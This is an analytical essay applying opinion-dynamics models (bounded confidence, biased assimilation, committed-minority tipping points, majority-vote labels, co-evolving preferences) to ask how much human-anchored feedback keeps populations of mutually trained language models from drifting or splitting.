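Ten models have refusal rates between 60 and 70, with an average of 65. Their evaluators want a rate of 20, but each model ignores any rate more than 20 points from its own. All ten models move to 65 in the next round and stay there, whether there is one evaluator or a thousand. Without this confidence limit, a thousand evaluators with the same weight as peers would bring the models to 20.4 in a single round.

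Extra evaluators can even reduce the number of models that reach the target. Suppose Model A refuses 39% of requests and Model B refuses 58%, with the same target of 20 and the same range of 20 points. The evaluators and B can both influence A, but only A can influence B, so the human signal has to reach B through A.

| Evaluators | A after one round | B after one round | Final positions |
|---|---|---|---|
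| 1 | 39.0 | 48.5 | Both at 20 |
| 4 | 29.5 | 48.5 | Both at 20 |
| 5 | 28.1 | 48.5 | A at 20, B at 48.5 |
| 10 | 24.8 | 48.5 | A at 20, B at 48.5 |

Five evaluators move A so quickly that it leaves B's range before B can follow, while fewer evaluators move A slowly enough for B to keep up.

*Bounded Confidence, Radical Groups, and Charismatic Leaders* (Hegselmann, 2014) found the same effect in larger groups. Hegselmann simulated 50 ordinary agents and between 1 and 50 "radicals" whose opinion was fixed at 0.9. For one range of confidence levels, adding radicals steadily reduced the number of ordinary agents who ended at the radicals' position. For another range, a few radicals won no followers, but as more were added, the number of followers suddenly jumped to all 50 and then fell.

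In the model, a group of m radicals has the same effect as one charismatic leader whose opinion counts m times. The result therefore applies to the weight of human feedback as well as the number of people who give it. Hegselmann used only one run for each combination, with evenly spaced starting opinions, and warned that random starting opinions might give different results. *Opinion dynamics under the influence of radical groups, charismatic leaders* (Hegselmann and Krause, 2015) later combined these cases and other constant signals in a single model.

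He also let ordinary agents average their confidence ranges with those of the agents they listened to. Since the radicals had a range of zero, listening to them made an agent less willing to listen to others. The whole group then shifted suddenly to the radical opinion only if the initial ranges were much wider. A training filter that adapted to the current model's output could tighten in a similar way.

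One remedy is to exempt the human-anchored signal from the filter. *On the Hegselmann-Krause conjecture in opinion dynamics* (2014) considers agents who give some fixed weight to the truth in every round and apply the confidence limit only to one another. If every model has such an anchor share, all of them converge on the target, however the peer weights change. The paper proves the harder result that agents with direct access to the truth all reach it even when others in the group have none.

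Evaluators could also move in stages. *Opinion Dynamics with Manipulative Agents* (2025) discusses influential agents who want to change their opinion without losing those who already rely on them. For the ten models at 65, evaluators could ask for a refusal rate of 50, then 35, then 20, waiting at each stage until the models reached it. This works only if the evaluators know roughly how far a target can be from the models' current rate and still influence them.

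A filter can fragment opinion even without a sharp cutoff. In *Algorithmic bias amplifies opinion fragmentation and polarization*, agents influenced each other only if their opinions differed by less than a confidence limit, and they were also more likely to meet others with similar opinions. A strong preference for similar partners increased the number of clusters. Even when a single cluster would eventually form, it could take too long for consensus to appear in practice. Small populations seemed especially vulnerable, which matters for a market with only a few major developers.

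Open-minded members can offset this. Noorazar reports that in a version where agents meet in pairs, agents who all have the same range reach consensus only if that range is about half the whole scale. When some agents are more open-minded than others, they can reach consensus even if the open-minded agents' range is well below that. The speed of sorting also matters in a model reviewed in *Opinion dynamics*, which polarizes when agents influence one another slowly but form links with similar agents much faster than they lose them.

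Developers could produce bounded confidence by discarding examples to which the current model assigns low probability, or by choosing only similar models as teachers. No training experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have shown such a filter splitting a population. The closest evidence comes from conversations, which leave the models' weights unchanged.

Probine and colleagues found that giving extra weight to like-minded neighbours improved their predictions by at most a few percent, and made no measurable difference once they included each model's pull towards its own fixed opinion. The agents saw a random selection of their neighbours' posts, so the test shows that models do little filtering of their own, but it doesn't show what happens when a pipeline filters posts for them.

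Jiang, Teng and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-based Modeling*, filtered what agents saw. They gave 50 agents starting opinions from Reddit comments on gun control or abortion. After each round, every agent linked to the five others whose current opinions were closest to its own starting opinion. The agents ran on Phi-4, a language model with 14.7 billion parameters, in some groups and followed a Friedkin-Johnsen-type numerical rule in others. Echo chambers formed in both kinds of group, whatever the initial network.

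| | Variance of opinions, language-model agents | Variance of opinions, numerical agents |
|---|---|---|
| Gun control | 0.26 | 0.62 |
| Abortion | 0.35 | 0.58 |

The language-model agents were therefore less polarized, even though they also sorted themselves into clusters. This is partly because the numerical rule gave each agent's starting opinion a weight of between 23% and 41%, whereas a language-model agent had only a text reminder of its original view. The rule for choosing neighbours created echo chambers even among agents that tended to agree, which is the more useful result for developers.

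### Weighing agreeable evidence more

A confidence limit can preserve existing differences, but it cannot push models beyond the positions where they started, whereas biased assimilation can. In 1979 the psychologists Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper showed people with opposing views the same inconclusive evidence. Each side readily accepted what supported its view and criticised the rest, and both sides became more extreme.

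Dandekar and colleagues turned this into an update rule for opinions between 0 and 1. Let s be the average opinion of an agent's neighbours, and γ the strength of its bias. (The paper writes b for γ, but b here stands for drift.) If the agent gives no separate weight to its previous opinion, then

x(t+1) = x^γ s / (x^γ s + (1 − x)^γ (1 − s))

The agent multiplies support for each side by its own support for that side, raised to the power γ. With γ = 0, the rule is plain averaging. In terms of odds, where the odds of x are x/(1 − x), it becomes

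odds of x(t+1) = odds of s × (odds of x)^γ

If the average of what an agent hears, s, stays fixed at 0.6 and γ is 0.5, below the threshold of 1, the agent settles at 0.69, somewhat above s. If γ is 2, above the threshold, the agent moves to 1 from any starting point above 0.4 and to 0 from any starting point below 0.4, so the same evidence can drive two agents to opposite extremes.

When two equal groups start on opposite sides of 0.5 and equally far from it, the outcome depends on γ and on c, the share of peer signal that crosses between the groups. The paper measures contact by the ratio of links within a group to links between groups. By its thresholds, converted to c, the groups converge when γ is below 2c, remain apart when γ is between 2c and 1, and move to opposite extremes when γ is 1 or above. With c = 0.05, the groups end as follows:

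| Bias γ | Group that starts below 0.5 | Group that starts above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.2 | 0.07 | 0.93 |
| 0.5 | 0.003 | 0.997 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |

The split can happen quickly. With γ = 1, groups that start at 0.4 and 0.6 are 0.37 apart after one round, 0.62 after two and 0.98 after four. Plain averaging would have reduced the gap from 0.2 to 0.13.

The consensus at low γ depends on a perfectly balanced start. Near 0.5, each round multiplies the difference between the groups by 1 + γ − 2c, and any lean they share by 1 + γ. With γ = 0.05, the difference shrinks while a shared lean doubles about every 14 rounds. A slightly unbalanced population would therefore agree and then move to one extreme together.

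A training filter that seems sensible can produce a γ of exactly 1. In one such filter, a model draws its own answer to each question and keeps a peer's answer only if the two match. If the model answers yes with probability x and its peers do so with probability s, it keeps yes answers in proportion to xs and no answers in proportion to (1 − x)(1 − s), which is the biased-assimilation rule. Dandekar and colleagues describe the same process with coloured balls drawn from urns. This rule sends the two groups to opposite extremes if they receive even slightly more answers from their own side than from the other.

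Human feedback can prevent this if it bypasses the filter. With a target of 0.5, small departures from the target die out if

h > γ / (1 + γ)

The required share is one sixth for γ = 0.2 and one half for γ = 1. If the human signal passes through the same filter as peer data, no share below 100% is enough at γ = 1. A model at 0.6 that gets 99% of its signal from evaluators at 0.5 still receives an average signal slightly above 0.5, and the filter amplifies that difference in every round.

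How a pipeline selects data can also polarize models, even when nobody discounts opposing evidence. Dandekar and colleagues studied three simple recommendation algorithms for readers who own different proportions of red and blue books. One algorithm recommends the single most relevant book. If a reader's books are mostly red, it recommends red books at a higher rate than their share of the reader's collection, even if the reader accepts both colours equally. The other two begin with more random sampling and polarize only readers who are already biased. A developer who always retrieved the peer examples most relevant to a model's existing data could create the same problem.

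Judges that favour answers from their own family are a likely source of biased assimilation, but the measured effect probably acts mainly through c. Awuni and colleagues found a 6.7-point family preference. Suppose a judge chooses between one answer from each of two families, and this preference raises its own family's share of wins from 50% to 56.7%, lowering c from 0.5 to 0.433. If the two families' evaluators' targets are 0 and 1 and h is 0.1, the lasting gap grows only from 0.10 to 0.11. A much larger effect would require judges to favour answers that agree with their own positions, not just familiar writing.

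No training experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have tested whether such judges drive models apart over many rounds. For conversations between models, Jiang and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Chuang and colleagues in which networks of language-model agents drifted towards consensus unless the researchers induced confirmation bias. This fits the theory, but also suggests that the models did not have enough of this bias by default to prevent consensus.

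### Similar models can still be divided

Most evidence suggests that models are growing more alike, including the training experiments in which models learned from one another's output. Models also look unusually similar when compared with people. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) compared answers to open-ended prompts in several languages. Repeated answers from the same model had an average cosine similarity of 0.857, compared with 0.657 for answers from different people. This comparison makes people look more varied, because it sets one model against several authors. But answers from most pairs of different models were also more similar than the human average. In Basque, however, people's answers were more alike than the models'.

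*Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive* (2026) found an even larger difference when models simulated survey participants. The variance of the simulated participants' preferences was below the human variance in all 270 matched analyses, and in the main comparisons it was only 0.4% to 10.5% of the human variance. The models could still reproduce recognisable political divisions, so a population can keep these divisions while losing most of the variation in its members' preferences.

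These findings count most against strong biased assimilation, which would make models more extreme than the people they learn from. They count less against a split caused by disagreement among evaluators, because the two-group formula predicts that models will be closer together than their evaluators whenever the groups have any contact. The similarity studies measured writing and simulated preferences at only one point in time, and much of the similarity may come from shared pretraining data rather than mutual training.

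Similarity among models also affects who is likely to fall outside a confidence range. If the models cluster closely, they can all influence one another, and a filter will not divide them. But people's preferences vary more widely, so the same filter could exclude many human evaluators. The models would then agree with one another but remain split from the people they are supposed to learn from.

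### Differences that people may want to keep

A lasting difference between models is not always a failure. People disagree about how cautious an assistant should be, and two models that serve different communities may reasonably answer some requests differently. At h = 0.1, raising c from 0.05 to 0.5 would reduce the gap between two groups of models from 0.53 to 0.10, but it would serve both communities worse, because each group's distance from its own users would grow from 0.24 to 0.45.

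Jiang and colleagues made a similar measurement, adding up each agent's disagreement with its neighbours and its distance from its own starting opinion. This total was 5.6 times the minimum possible on the same network for the language-model agents and 1.1 times for the numerical agents. Distance from their own starting opinions made up 44% of the language-model agents' total and 16% of the numerical agents'. The language-model agents' opinions drew closer largely because the agents gave up their own positions. Those positions were assigned, so the agents may have lost nothing, but the loss would be real if each agent represented a person.

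Pluralism is a weaker defence of models that simply follow their majority users. Suppose half of all users want 0 and half want 1. A single model at 0.5 is 0.5 away from everyone. If two models instead have audiences split 90–10 in opposite directions, and each model sits at its audience's average, they are only 0.18 away from their users on average, but the minority in each audience is 0.9 away, up from 0.5.

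The defence also depends on how the difference arose. When models differ because their evaluators do, the gap closes if the evaluators come to agree, shrinking by 19% per round at h = 0.1 and c = 0.05. Camps outside one another's confidence ranges can stay where they are even if all the evaluators agree, and models with a strong bias towards evidence that supports their views can stay at extremes that no user wanted. Only the first kind of difference reliably reflects what people currently want. Even then, pluralism is hard to justify on some questions. Two communities may want different levels of caution about medical advice, but both need the model to give the correct dose.

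## Tipping points when models copy the majority

Some choices have no midpoint, such as which of two drug doses to recommend or which answer wins a vote among judges. If models adopt whichever option most of their peers hold, a few extra stubborn agents can change the outcome. Researchers call stubborn agents who back the same option committed members. They win over almost everyone once their share of the population passes a critical level, and hardly anyone before that.

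### Copying one member at random

Discrete choices alone do not create a threshold. In the voter model, each person copies a random contact, so opinions on average follow the same linear rule as when people average their contacts' opinions. If 1% of a well-mixed population is committed to option A and nobody is committed to B, the share holding B halves about every 69 rounds and eventually reaches zero. The error halved at the same rate when the anchor share was 0.01.

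When committed members oppose one another, their relative numbers determine the average split. *On the Role of Zealotry in the Voter Model* simulated 1,000 fully connected voters. With 120 committed to one side and 60 to the other, two thirds of the population held the first side's opinion on average, and with 162 against 18, nine tenths did. The split can vary widely around this average. With only one committed member on each side, every split is equally likely in the long run. Yildiz and colleagues, whose work Noorazar surveys, also studied how stubborn agents with opposing views affect convergence.

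### Copying a majority

Suppose that in each round every ordinary member asks three random members and adopts the option that at least two of them hold. A share c of the population is committed to A, and everyone else starts with B. If y is the share of the whole population that holds A, then

y(t+1) = c + (1 − c)(3y² − 2y³)

where y on the right is the current share and 3y² − 2y³ is the probability that at least two of the three hold A. When A is rare, this probability is much smaller than y. At y = 0.1 it is only 0.028, so a small minority has less influence than its numbers suggest.

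Setting y(t+1) equal to y and leaving out full agreement on A gives

c = y(1 − 2y) / (1 + y(1 − 2y))

The right-hand side reaches its maximum of 1/9 at y = 1/4. With 10% committed, the population stalls when 16.7% hold A. With 12% committed, it cannot stall, and everyone ends up with A. Unlike under the linear rule with anchors, the outcome also depends on the starting point. With 10% committed, everyone would still end up with A if more than a third of the population held it at the start.

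The critical share depends heavily on how many opinions each member consults.

| How an ordinary member chooses | Critical share |
|---|---|
| Copies one random member | None |
| Majority of three random members | 11.1% |
| Majority of its own opinion and two others | 17.2% |
| Majority of five random members | 16.5% |
| Majority of eleven random members | 24.2% |
| Majority of the whole population | 50% |

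Large samples help the existing majority because they rarely contain a majority for A, the minority opinion, by chance. Counting a member's own opinion also slows change. The version that counts it is the Galam model with groups of three, in which members repeatedly shuffle into groups and each group adopts its majority opinion.

### The naming game and the 10% figure

The best-known threshold comes from the naming game, a model of how people agree on a word. *Social consensus through the influence of committed minorities* (Xie, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2011) studies a version with two words, A and B, in which each member knows one or both. A random speaker says one of its words to a random listener. If the listener already knows the word, both drop any other word. If not, the listener adds it. A listener who knows only B must therefore hear A twice, without dropping A in between, before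 giving up B.

In a large, fully connected population, the critical share is 9.79%. Just below it, about 65% of the population still knows only B. A finite population always agrees on A eventually, because a large enough random fluctuation will occur. But below the critical share, the time this takes grows exponentially with population size, so doubling the population roughly squares it. Above the critical share, the time grows only with the logarithm of population size.

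Small changes to the rules move the figure:

- If only the listener updates after a successful exchange, the threshold falls to about 7%, according to *Committed activists and the reshaping of status-quo social consensus* (2015).
- If members differ in how committed they are, it lies between 10% and 40%, according to the review *The Emergence of Consensus* (2017).
- If the uncommitted members hold many different opinions, it falls, as *Analysis of the high dimensional naming game with committed minorities* (2015) found.

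A rival committed group can remove the tipping point. *Evolution of Opinions on Social Networks* found that once enough members are committed to B, adding members committed to A produces only gradual gains for A. Human evaluators could serve as the rival group, protecting a population of models from a sudden takeover by a source that doesn't change, such as a frozen teacher model.

At the low end, *Group interactions modulate critical mass dynamics in social convention* (2021) reports a simulation in which one committed member overturned the convention of 327 people, a share of 0.3%. The simulated members interacted in groups and did not always communicate successfully. A very low threshold is therefore possible, though this case doesn't show that it is typical.

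### People tip near 25%

*Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018) tested the idea on people. According to the review *Data-informed modeling of the formation, persistence, and evolution of social norms* (2024), 194 participants in ten groups played an online game in which they agreed on a name for a face. The researchers then added committed members who always used a different name and made up 15% to 35% of the group. Minorities of 17%, 19% and 21% failed to change the name, while minorities of 25% or more succeeded, according to Atlas of Science's *The 25 percent tipping point for social change*.

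In groups of about 20, each person is about five percentage points, so the experiment can't locate the threshold more precisely than that. Differences in memory could explain the gap between 10% and 25%. In the naming game, a member can abandon a word after two exchanges, but people may want to see a new name several times before they switch. The majority calculation gives 24% if it requires a majority among eleven remembered choices, though other assumptions could produce the same figure.

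Simulations that include inertia and a taste for new trends give a similar range. *Collective patterns of social diffusion are shaped by individual inertia and trend-seeking* simulated a population of 1,000. The new behaviour never spread within 50,000 steps when less than 19% of members were committed to it, and always spread quickly when more than 25% were. Between those levels, the delay depended on how many members liked to explore.

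### Conventions in groups of language models

Language models playing the same kind of game have no common threshold. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) paired agents at random and had each choose one of two letters. Both agents gained 100 points if their letters matched and lost 50 if they did not. Each agent saw a record of its last few encounters, but its weights never changed.

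Groups that started without a convention tended to settle on one letter, which the researchers called the strong convention. In a separate test, every agent began with a memory of complete agreement on one letter, and the researchers added agents that always used the other.

| Model | Population | Committed agents needed to overturn the strong convention | Committed agents needed to overturn the weak convention |
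|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48 | 6 (13%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 2 70B | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

In the Llama 3.1 population, agreement on the weak letter collapsed without any committed agents. For three of the four models, the number of evaluators needed would therefore depend on whether people wanted the behaviour the models already tended towards. The exact figures are less certain than the differences, because Llama 3 had only three runs per condition and the other models had ten. Those other models also had to switch within 30 rounds, so a smaller minority might have succeeded later.

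Testing one model alone would not have revealed which letter was strong. Llama 3.1 agents with no memory chose the letter M 50.8% of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from an even choice. By their third interaction they chose it 56.3% of the time, and all 40 groups that started without a convention settled on it. The agents responded differently to histories that were identical except that the letters were swapped, and repeated interaction amplified the difference.

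Larger groups make this outcome more certain. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025) recorded how four models responded to every possible memory and used those responses to simulate large populations. Small groups could settle on either of two words by chance, but above a certain size every group that reached agreement chose the strong word. That size ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. Interaction could also reverse a preference. A single Llama agent preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay".

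### Measuring the pull towards the majority

Other experiments show an agent everyone else's choices and ask it to choose. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, did this with arbitrary options. For nearly all the models, the probability of choosing A was close to

P = ½ [tanh(βm) + 1]

where m is the share holding A minus the share holding B, and tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. The number β measures how strongly the model follows the majority. If β is below one, no lasting majority forms. In groups of 50, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus agents reached full agreement in all 20 simulations, while GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku agents never did. For most models, β fell as groups grew. Llama 3 70B agents could reliably agree in groups of up to about 30, and GPT-4 Turbo agents in groups of up to about 1,000.

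De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, extended the formula to options that models care about, using nine models and 100 pairs of opinions. They replaced βm with β(m + k), where k is the model's own lean towards A. (The paper writes h for this lean.) If there are z committed supporters of A for every ordinary agent, the ordinary agents see an overall majority of (m + z)/(1 + z), and their position settles where

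m = tanh[β((m + z)/(1 + z) + k)]

Solving this for a population that starts with B gives the critical share of committed members among all agents.

| Pull towards the majority, β | Models' own lean, k | Critical share |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0 | 9% |
| 2 | 0 | 16% |
| 3 | 0 | 24% |
| 3 | 0.2 towards the committed members' option | 13% |
| 3 | 0.2 away from it | 36% |

A lean of 0.2 at β = 3 means that an agent that sees an even split picks its preferred option 77% of the time. The critical share can be nearly three times as large when this moderate preference works against the committed members as when it works for them. De Marzo and colleagues measured tipping points close to the theory's predictions across models and opinion pairs.

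The experiments also showed that a temporary minority can have a lasting effect. When 35 committed agents joined 50 ordinary agents running on Gemma 3 27B in a test on gender self-identification and biological sex classification, the ordinary agents switched sides and did not switch back after the committed agents left. On renewable and non-renewable energy, even 225 committed agents had no lasting effect, because the model's own bias was strong enough to return the group to its original position.

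The paper reports that fewer than 10% committed agents were sometimes enough to switch a group, but the lasting switch in its main example used 41% of all agents. The paper calls a group "misaligned" when it has settled against the preference its members show when they start from an even split, regardless of which outcome people would prefer. Gemma groups could stay misaligned on more than 60% of the opinion pairs, compared with about 30% for GPT-5 Mini. The agents had no memory and did not see their own previous opinion, and their weights did not change.

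### Majority votes as training labels

Majority-following affects a model's weights when a developer uses votes as training labels. Several models answer a question, or one model answers it many times, and the most common answer becomes the label for everyone. Suppose there are two possible answers. A share q of the votes comes from human-anchored evaluators who are always right, and each remaining vote is independently right with probability p. The expected share of correct votes is q + (1 − q)p, so a large vote gives the right label if

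q > (½ − p) / (1 − p)

| Probability that a model is right, p | Required share of anchored votes |
|---|---|
| 0.5 or more | None (at exactly 0.5, any positive share) |
| 0.45 | 9% |
| 0.4 | 17% |
| 0.3 | 29% |
| 0.2 | 38% |

The threshold is sharper when more votes are counted. At p = 0.4, raising the anchored share from 15% to 20% moves the majority of 10,000 votes from almost certainly wrong to almost certainly right. With 100 votes, the same increase raises the chance of a correct majority only from about 37% to 63%.

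Open-ended questions usually need fewer anchored votes, because wrong answers can split the vote. If the most common wrong answer has probability w, the right answer wins a large vote when

q > (w − p) / (1 + w − p)

At p = 0.3, the required share is 29% if all the wrong votes go to the same answer, but 9% if the most common wrong answer gets only 40% of the models' votes. If no wrong answer gets more than 30%, any positive share is enough.

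A model's average accuracy can be misleading because p varies from question to question. Suppose each model is right with probability 0.8 on 80 of 100 questions and 0.2 on the other 20, for an average accuracy of 68%. A majority vote among many models would label the first 80 questions correctly and the other 20 incorrectly, so a model that learned these labels perfectly would score 80%. The developer would see a gain, but the model's chance of answering each of the 20 hard questions correctly would have fallen from 0.2 to zero. The developer could not detect the problem by measuring agreement among the original models, because with two possible answers, 80% of them agree on every question.

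Repeated training makes the early rounds particularly important. Suppose p starts at 0.4 and each round moves the models a fifth of the way towards the winning answer. With 20% anchored votes, the right answer wins and p rises to 0.52, after which large votes stay correct without human help. With 15%, the wrong answer wins, and after two rounds p has fallen to 0.26 and the anchored share needed for the right answer to win has doubled from 17% to 33%.

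Labels from a majority vote reward agreement rather than correctness. If every model answers "A" to every question, they all match the majority and receive full marks, however many of the answers are wrong. Training could therefore improve accuracy at first, by making models more consistent on questions they usually get right, and later destroy it if the models all learn to give the same answer regardless of the question.

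The formula also assumes that models vote independently. *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* (Dolan, 2026) describes experiments by Bellina and colleagues in which models answered simple visual questions perfectly when alone, but often gave the wrong answer after seeing that a group had chosen it. They conformed more when the group was supposedly made up of scientists or judges than children or chatbots. Developers should therefore collect the votes before the models see one another's answers. Even then, models that learned the same mistake will repeat it, which lowers p on that question however many of them vote.

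### When a fixed percentage is a sensible target

A fixed percentage makes sense when the pipeline uses votes to pick one answer per question and the developer can estimate p for that kind of question. The required number of evaluators then grows in proportion to the number of models. If every vote counts equally and there are two possible answers, N models need more than (1 − 2p)N evaluators. At p = 0.4, that is more than 20 evaluators for 100 models and more than 200 for 1,000.

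No single percentage suits every population, since thresholds for groups of language models ranged from zero to 67% in the same game. When models average instead, the required share depends on drift and tolerance, and the earlier 9% example is close to the naming game's 10% only by coincidence. A developer has to measure the threshold for the models in use, running a separate test with the group starting in agreement on each option, and then allow a margin above the higher figure.

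The distinction also affects how to use a human budget that is too small. Under averaging, an anchor share of 5% still pulls every model towards the target. In a large majority vote with p = 0.4, spreading a 5% share of human votes evenly over all the questions would change no labels. Concentrating the same votes on a quarter of the questions would raise the human share there to 20%, enough to correct their labels.

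## Human evaluators who shift or share errors

The majority-vote thresholds assume that evaluators are always right, and the drift formula assumes that they never change their minds. Real evaluators use the models they judge, read text that models wrote, and follow the same instructions as their colleagues. All of this can weaken an anchor even if the number of evaluators stays the same.

### Evaluators who are partly persuaded

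Suppose an evaluator keeps a weight s on an original view and gives the remaining 1 − s to whatever the models now do. If the models have an error of e, the evaluator asks for something that is off by (1 − s)e. With drift b and anchor share h, the models' next error is

(1 − h)(e + b) + h(1 − s)e

At the convergence point this equals e, so

e = (1 − h)b / (hs)

Half-persuaded evaluators (s = 0.5) therefore double the lasting error. Keeping the error within a tolerance ε now requires h ≥ b/(b + sε). The table assumes a drift of one point per round.

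| Weight on original view, s | Lasting error at h = 0.1 | Anchor share needed for a ten-point limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 9% |
| 0.5 | 18 | 17% |
| 0.2 | 45 | 33% |
| 0.1 | 90 | 50% |
| 0 | no limit | no share below 100% is enough |

At s = 0, nothing anchors the system. Even without drift, the models stay wherever they happen to be, and the evaluators approve.

The formula assumes that evaluators are continually pulled back towards their original view. It does not cover evaluators who move a little each round and never return. Suppose h is 0.1, drift is one point per round, and evaluators move 1% of the way towards the models each round. The models end up 8.2 points ahead of what the evaluators currently want, while both move away from the original target by 0.08 points per round, without limit. A developer who compared the models only with current human judgements would see a steady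 gap, slightly smaller than the nine points that fixed evaluators would produce.

### Preferences that follow the model

Wei and colleagues study this second kind of change in their work on co-evolving preferences. After each round of curation and training, people's preferences move a fixed fraction of the way towards the average features of the new output.

Without reference data, any output can become the only one the model produces and the only one people want, and this state then sustains itself. Wei and colleagues call this "winner lock-in". Their theorem guarantees it only when the model and the users are already close to that state, but a small calculation with their equations shows how it can happen from further away.

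Suppose a model gives answer A 10% of the time and answer B 90% of the time. People initially prefer A, with a reward of 0.75 for A and 0.25 for B, and choose among many candidates. A takes over if their preferences are fixed or move 5% of the way towards the model's output each round. If they move 10% of the way, A rises to 39% of the output by the ninth round and then declines towards zero, because by then people have come to prefer B. Users surveyed at the end would be satisfied, although the model had settled on the answer they originally liked less.

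The experiments show lock-in, but not this reversal. An image model began with ten classes in roughly equal numbers, and its simulated users preferred airplanes. After 20 rounds of training only on curated output, more than 95% of its images were airplanes. When the users preferred cats, cats came to dominate its output. A different type of image model reached 58% to 59% airplanes after ten rounds in three runs. GPT-2, trained on news with users who preferred sports, produced more than 90% sports news by the tenth round.

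Fixed preferences would have led to the same winners, so these runs provide little evidence about co-evolution. In the main experiments, users' preferences moved only 1% of the way toward the model's output each round. When the researchers raised this to 30%, lock-in took longer because the preferences first followed the model's output while it was still varied. A better test would start the model and its users on opposite sides, as in the calculation.

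Wei and colleagues prove that, with enough reference data, training converges to the same outcome from any starting point. When 90% of the training images were real, the classes stayed close to equal whether users began by preferring airplanes or cats. When half the images were real, airplanes levelled off at around 50%. At the experiments' settings, the proven limit on the curated share is about 11 times stricter when preferences can change.

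Text was harder to control. GPT-2 did not cover topics equally, even when it trained only on evenly mixed real news. Wei and colleagues designed a reference set to keep world news at 15% of the output. World news made up 14% with that set, compared with 12% with an evenly mixed reference set.

### The lock-in hypothesis

People can also become confidently wrong without anyone introducing a bias. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models a group of people who repeatedly measure an unknown quantity, each with some random error, and consult a language model that combines everyone's beliefs. They treat the language model as an independent source, although its output already reflects their own beliefs. They therefore count the same evidence twice, and the language model then learns from their inflated confidence.

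Let N − 1 people share one model, let λ_1 be the model's trust in each person, and let λ_2 be each person's trust in the model. Trust here is a discount on the confidence that the other party reports. The group locks in to a false belief if

(N − 1)λ_1λ_2 > 1

With 100 people, trust above 0.1 in both directions crosses the threshold. Above it, borrowed confidence grows exponentially while a person's own evidence grows steadily, so the weight on that evidence, which plays the role of s, shrinks to zero. Below it, the weight settles at a positive value. In the paper's equations, 100 people with trust of 0.05 in each direction keep about 71% of the weight on their own measurements. Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to trust each source less as a group grows, so a large population does not automatically cross the threshold.

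The theorem shows that the group will not reach the exact truth, but the group can still end up close to it. If the 100 people have trust of 0.15 in each direction, the same equations give a typical final error of only about 6% of the error in a single measurement. The error is small because the early rounds average the measurements of 100 people. The averaging would not help if everyone made the same mistake.

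*Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026) proposes reducing double counting by training models to give less weight to reports that repeat earlier ones. In a simulated three-round loop between models and people, this reduced drift and related errors by 65% to 91% on average. The simulation used a formula in place of people, so the result does not show how real users would respond.

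### Simulated believers and real users

Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop with 100 agents running on GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model. The agents held opinions from a Reddit debating forum and consulted an "authority", another copy of the model that summarised everyone's opinions. On all four topics, the agents' opinions converged near 0.1 or 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. On whether Ruth Bader Ginsburg should have retired from the US Supreme Court earlier, the average moved from about 0.5 to about 0.9. Plain averaging would have left it near 0.5, so the shift probably came from the language model.

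Later studies suggest that such agents are too easy to persuade, though none tests the hypothesis itself. Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, asked 391 people in the UK for their opinions before and after they read three Reddit comments, and had six language models simulate each person. The people kept their original opinion more often than the models did, but moved further when they changed it. Most of the models overused neutral answers, which is the opposite of the extremes in the lock-in simulation. *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (2026) likewise found that other people's opinions swayed language models more easily than they swayed humans. A simulation with these agents would tend to underestimate s.

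Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence about real users in WildChat, a record of about 838,000 conversations on a free site that gave access to OpenAI's models. They measured the variety of moral, political and religious concepts in users' messages. On their main measure, the trend turned downwards after each of three model updates. Over the whole period, variety fell among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 Turbo users. Among heavy users, whom the researchers followed individually, all six measures pointed towards a loss of variety after updates, but only two were statistically significant. The researchers describe the evidence as preliminary because other changes could have coincided with the updates.

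A loss of variety on WildChat could also reflect changes in who was using the site. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) compared a larger release of WildChat with the conversations of about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot. WildChat contained unusually many expert users and automated requests, although Qiu and colleagues had removed many repeated prompts from their version. Copilot users' habits hardly changed over six months, and overall usage changed mainly because newcomers behaved differently. Neither study measured what users believed.

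### AI-written text in human networks

AI can also influence evaluators through what other people post. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, asked nine language models to draft or improve social media posts on 13 contested topics while preserving their meaning. The models still shifted the opinions the posts expressed, for example in favour of gun control and against atheism. Models from five families had largely similar biases.

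The researchers then added AI editing to the Friedkin-Johnsen rule. In their simplest version, every opinion that people see has moved a fraction g of the way towards a position the AI treats as neutral. If everyone gives their own original opinion a weight of h and influence is balanced across the network, the long-run shift in the average opinion is the bias of a single edit multiplied by

(1 − h) / (h + (1 − h)g)

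With h and g both at 0.1, the multiplier is 4.7. As g approaches zero, the multiplier approaches (1 − h)/h, the same as in the drift formula. In simulations on a network of about 80,000 Twitter users, with 60% of them using AI to edit their posts, the shift reached 8.9 times the one-off bias. Real models produced the bias in the text, but the changes of opinion were simulated.

A platform's instructions can create a bias too. Tsirtsis and colleagues reproduced a feature on X that uses the Grok model to explain posts, and tested it on 78 posts about abortion. Grok's explanations supported pro-life posts more often than pro-choice ones. The difference was no longer statistically significant when the researchers removed the guideline to challenge "mainstream narratives".

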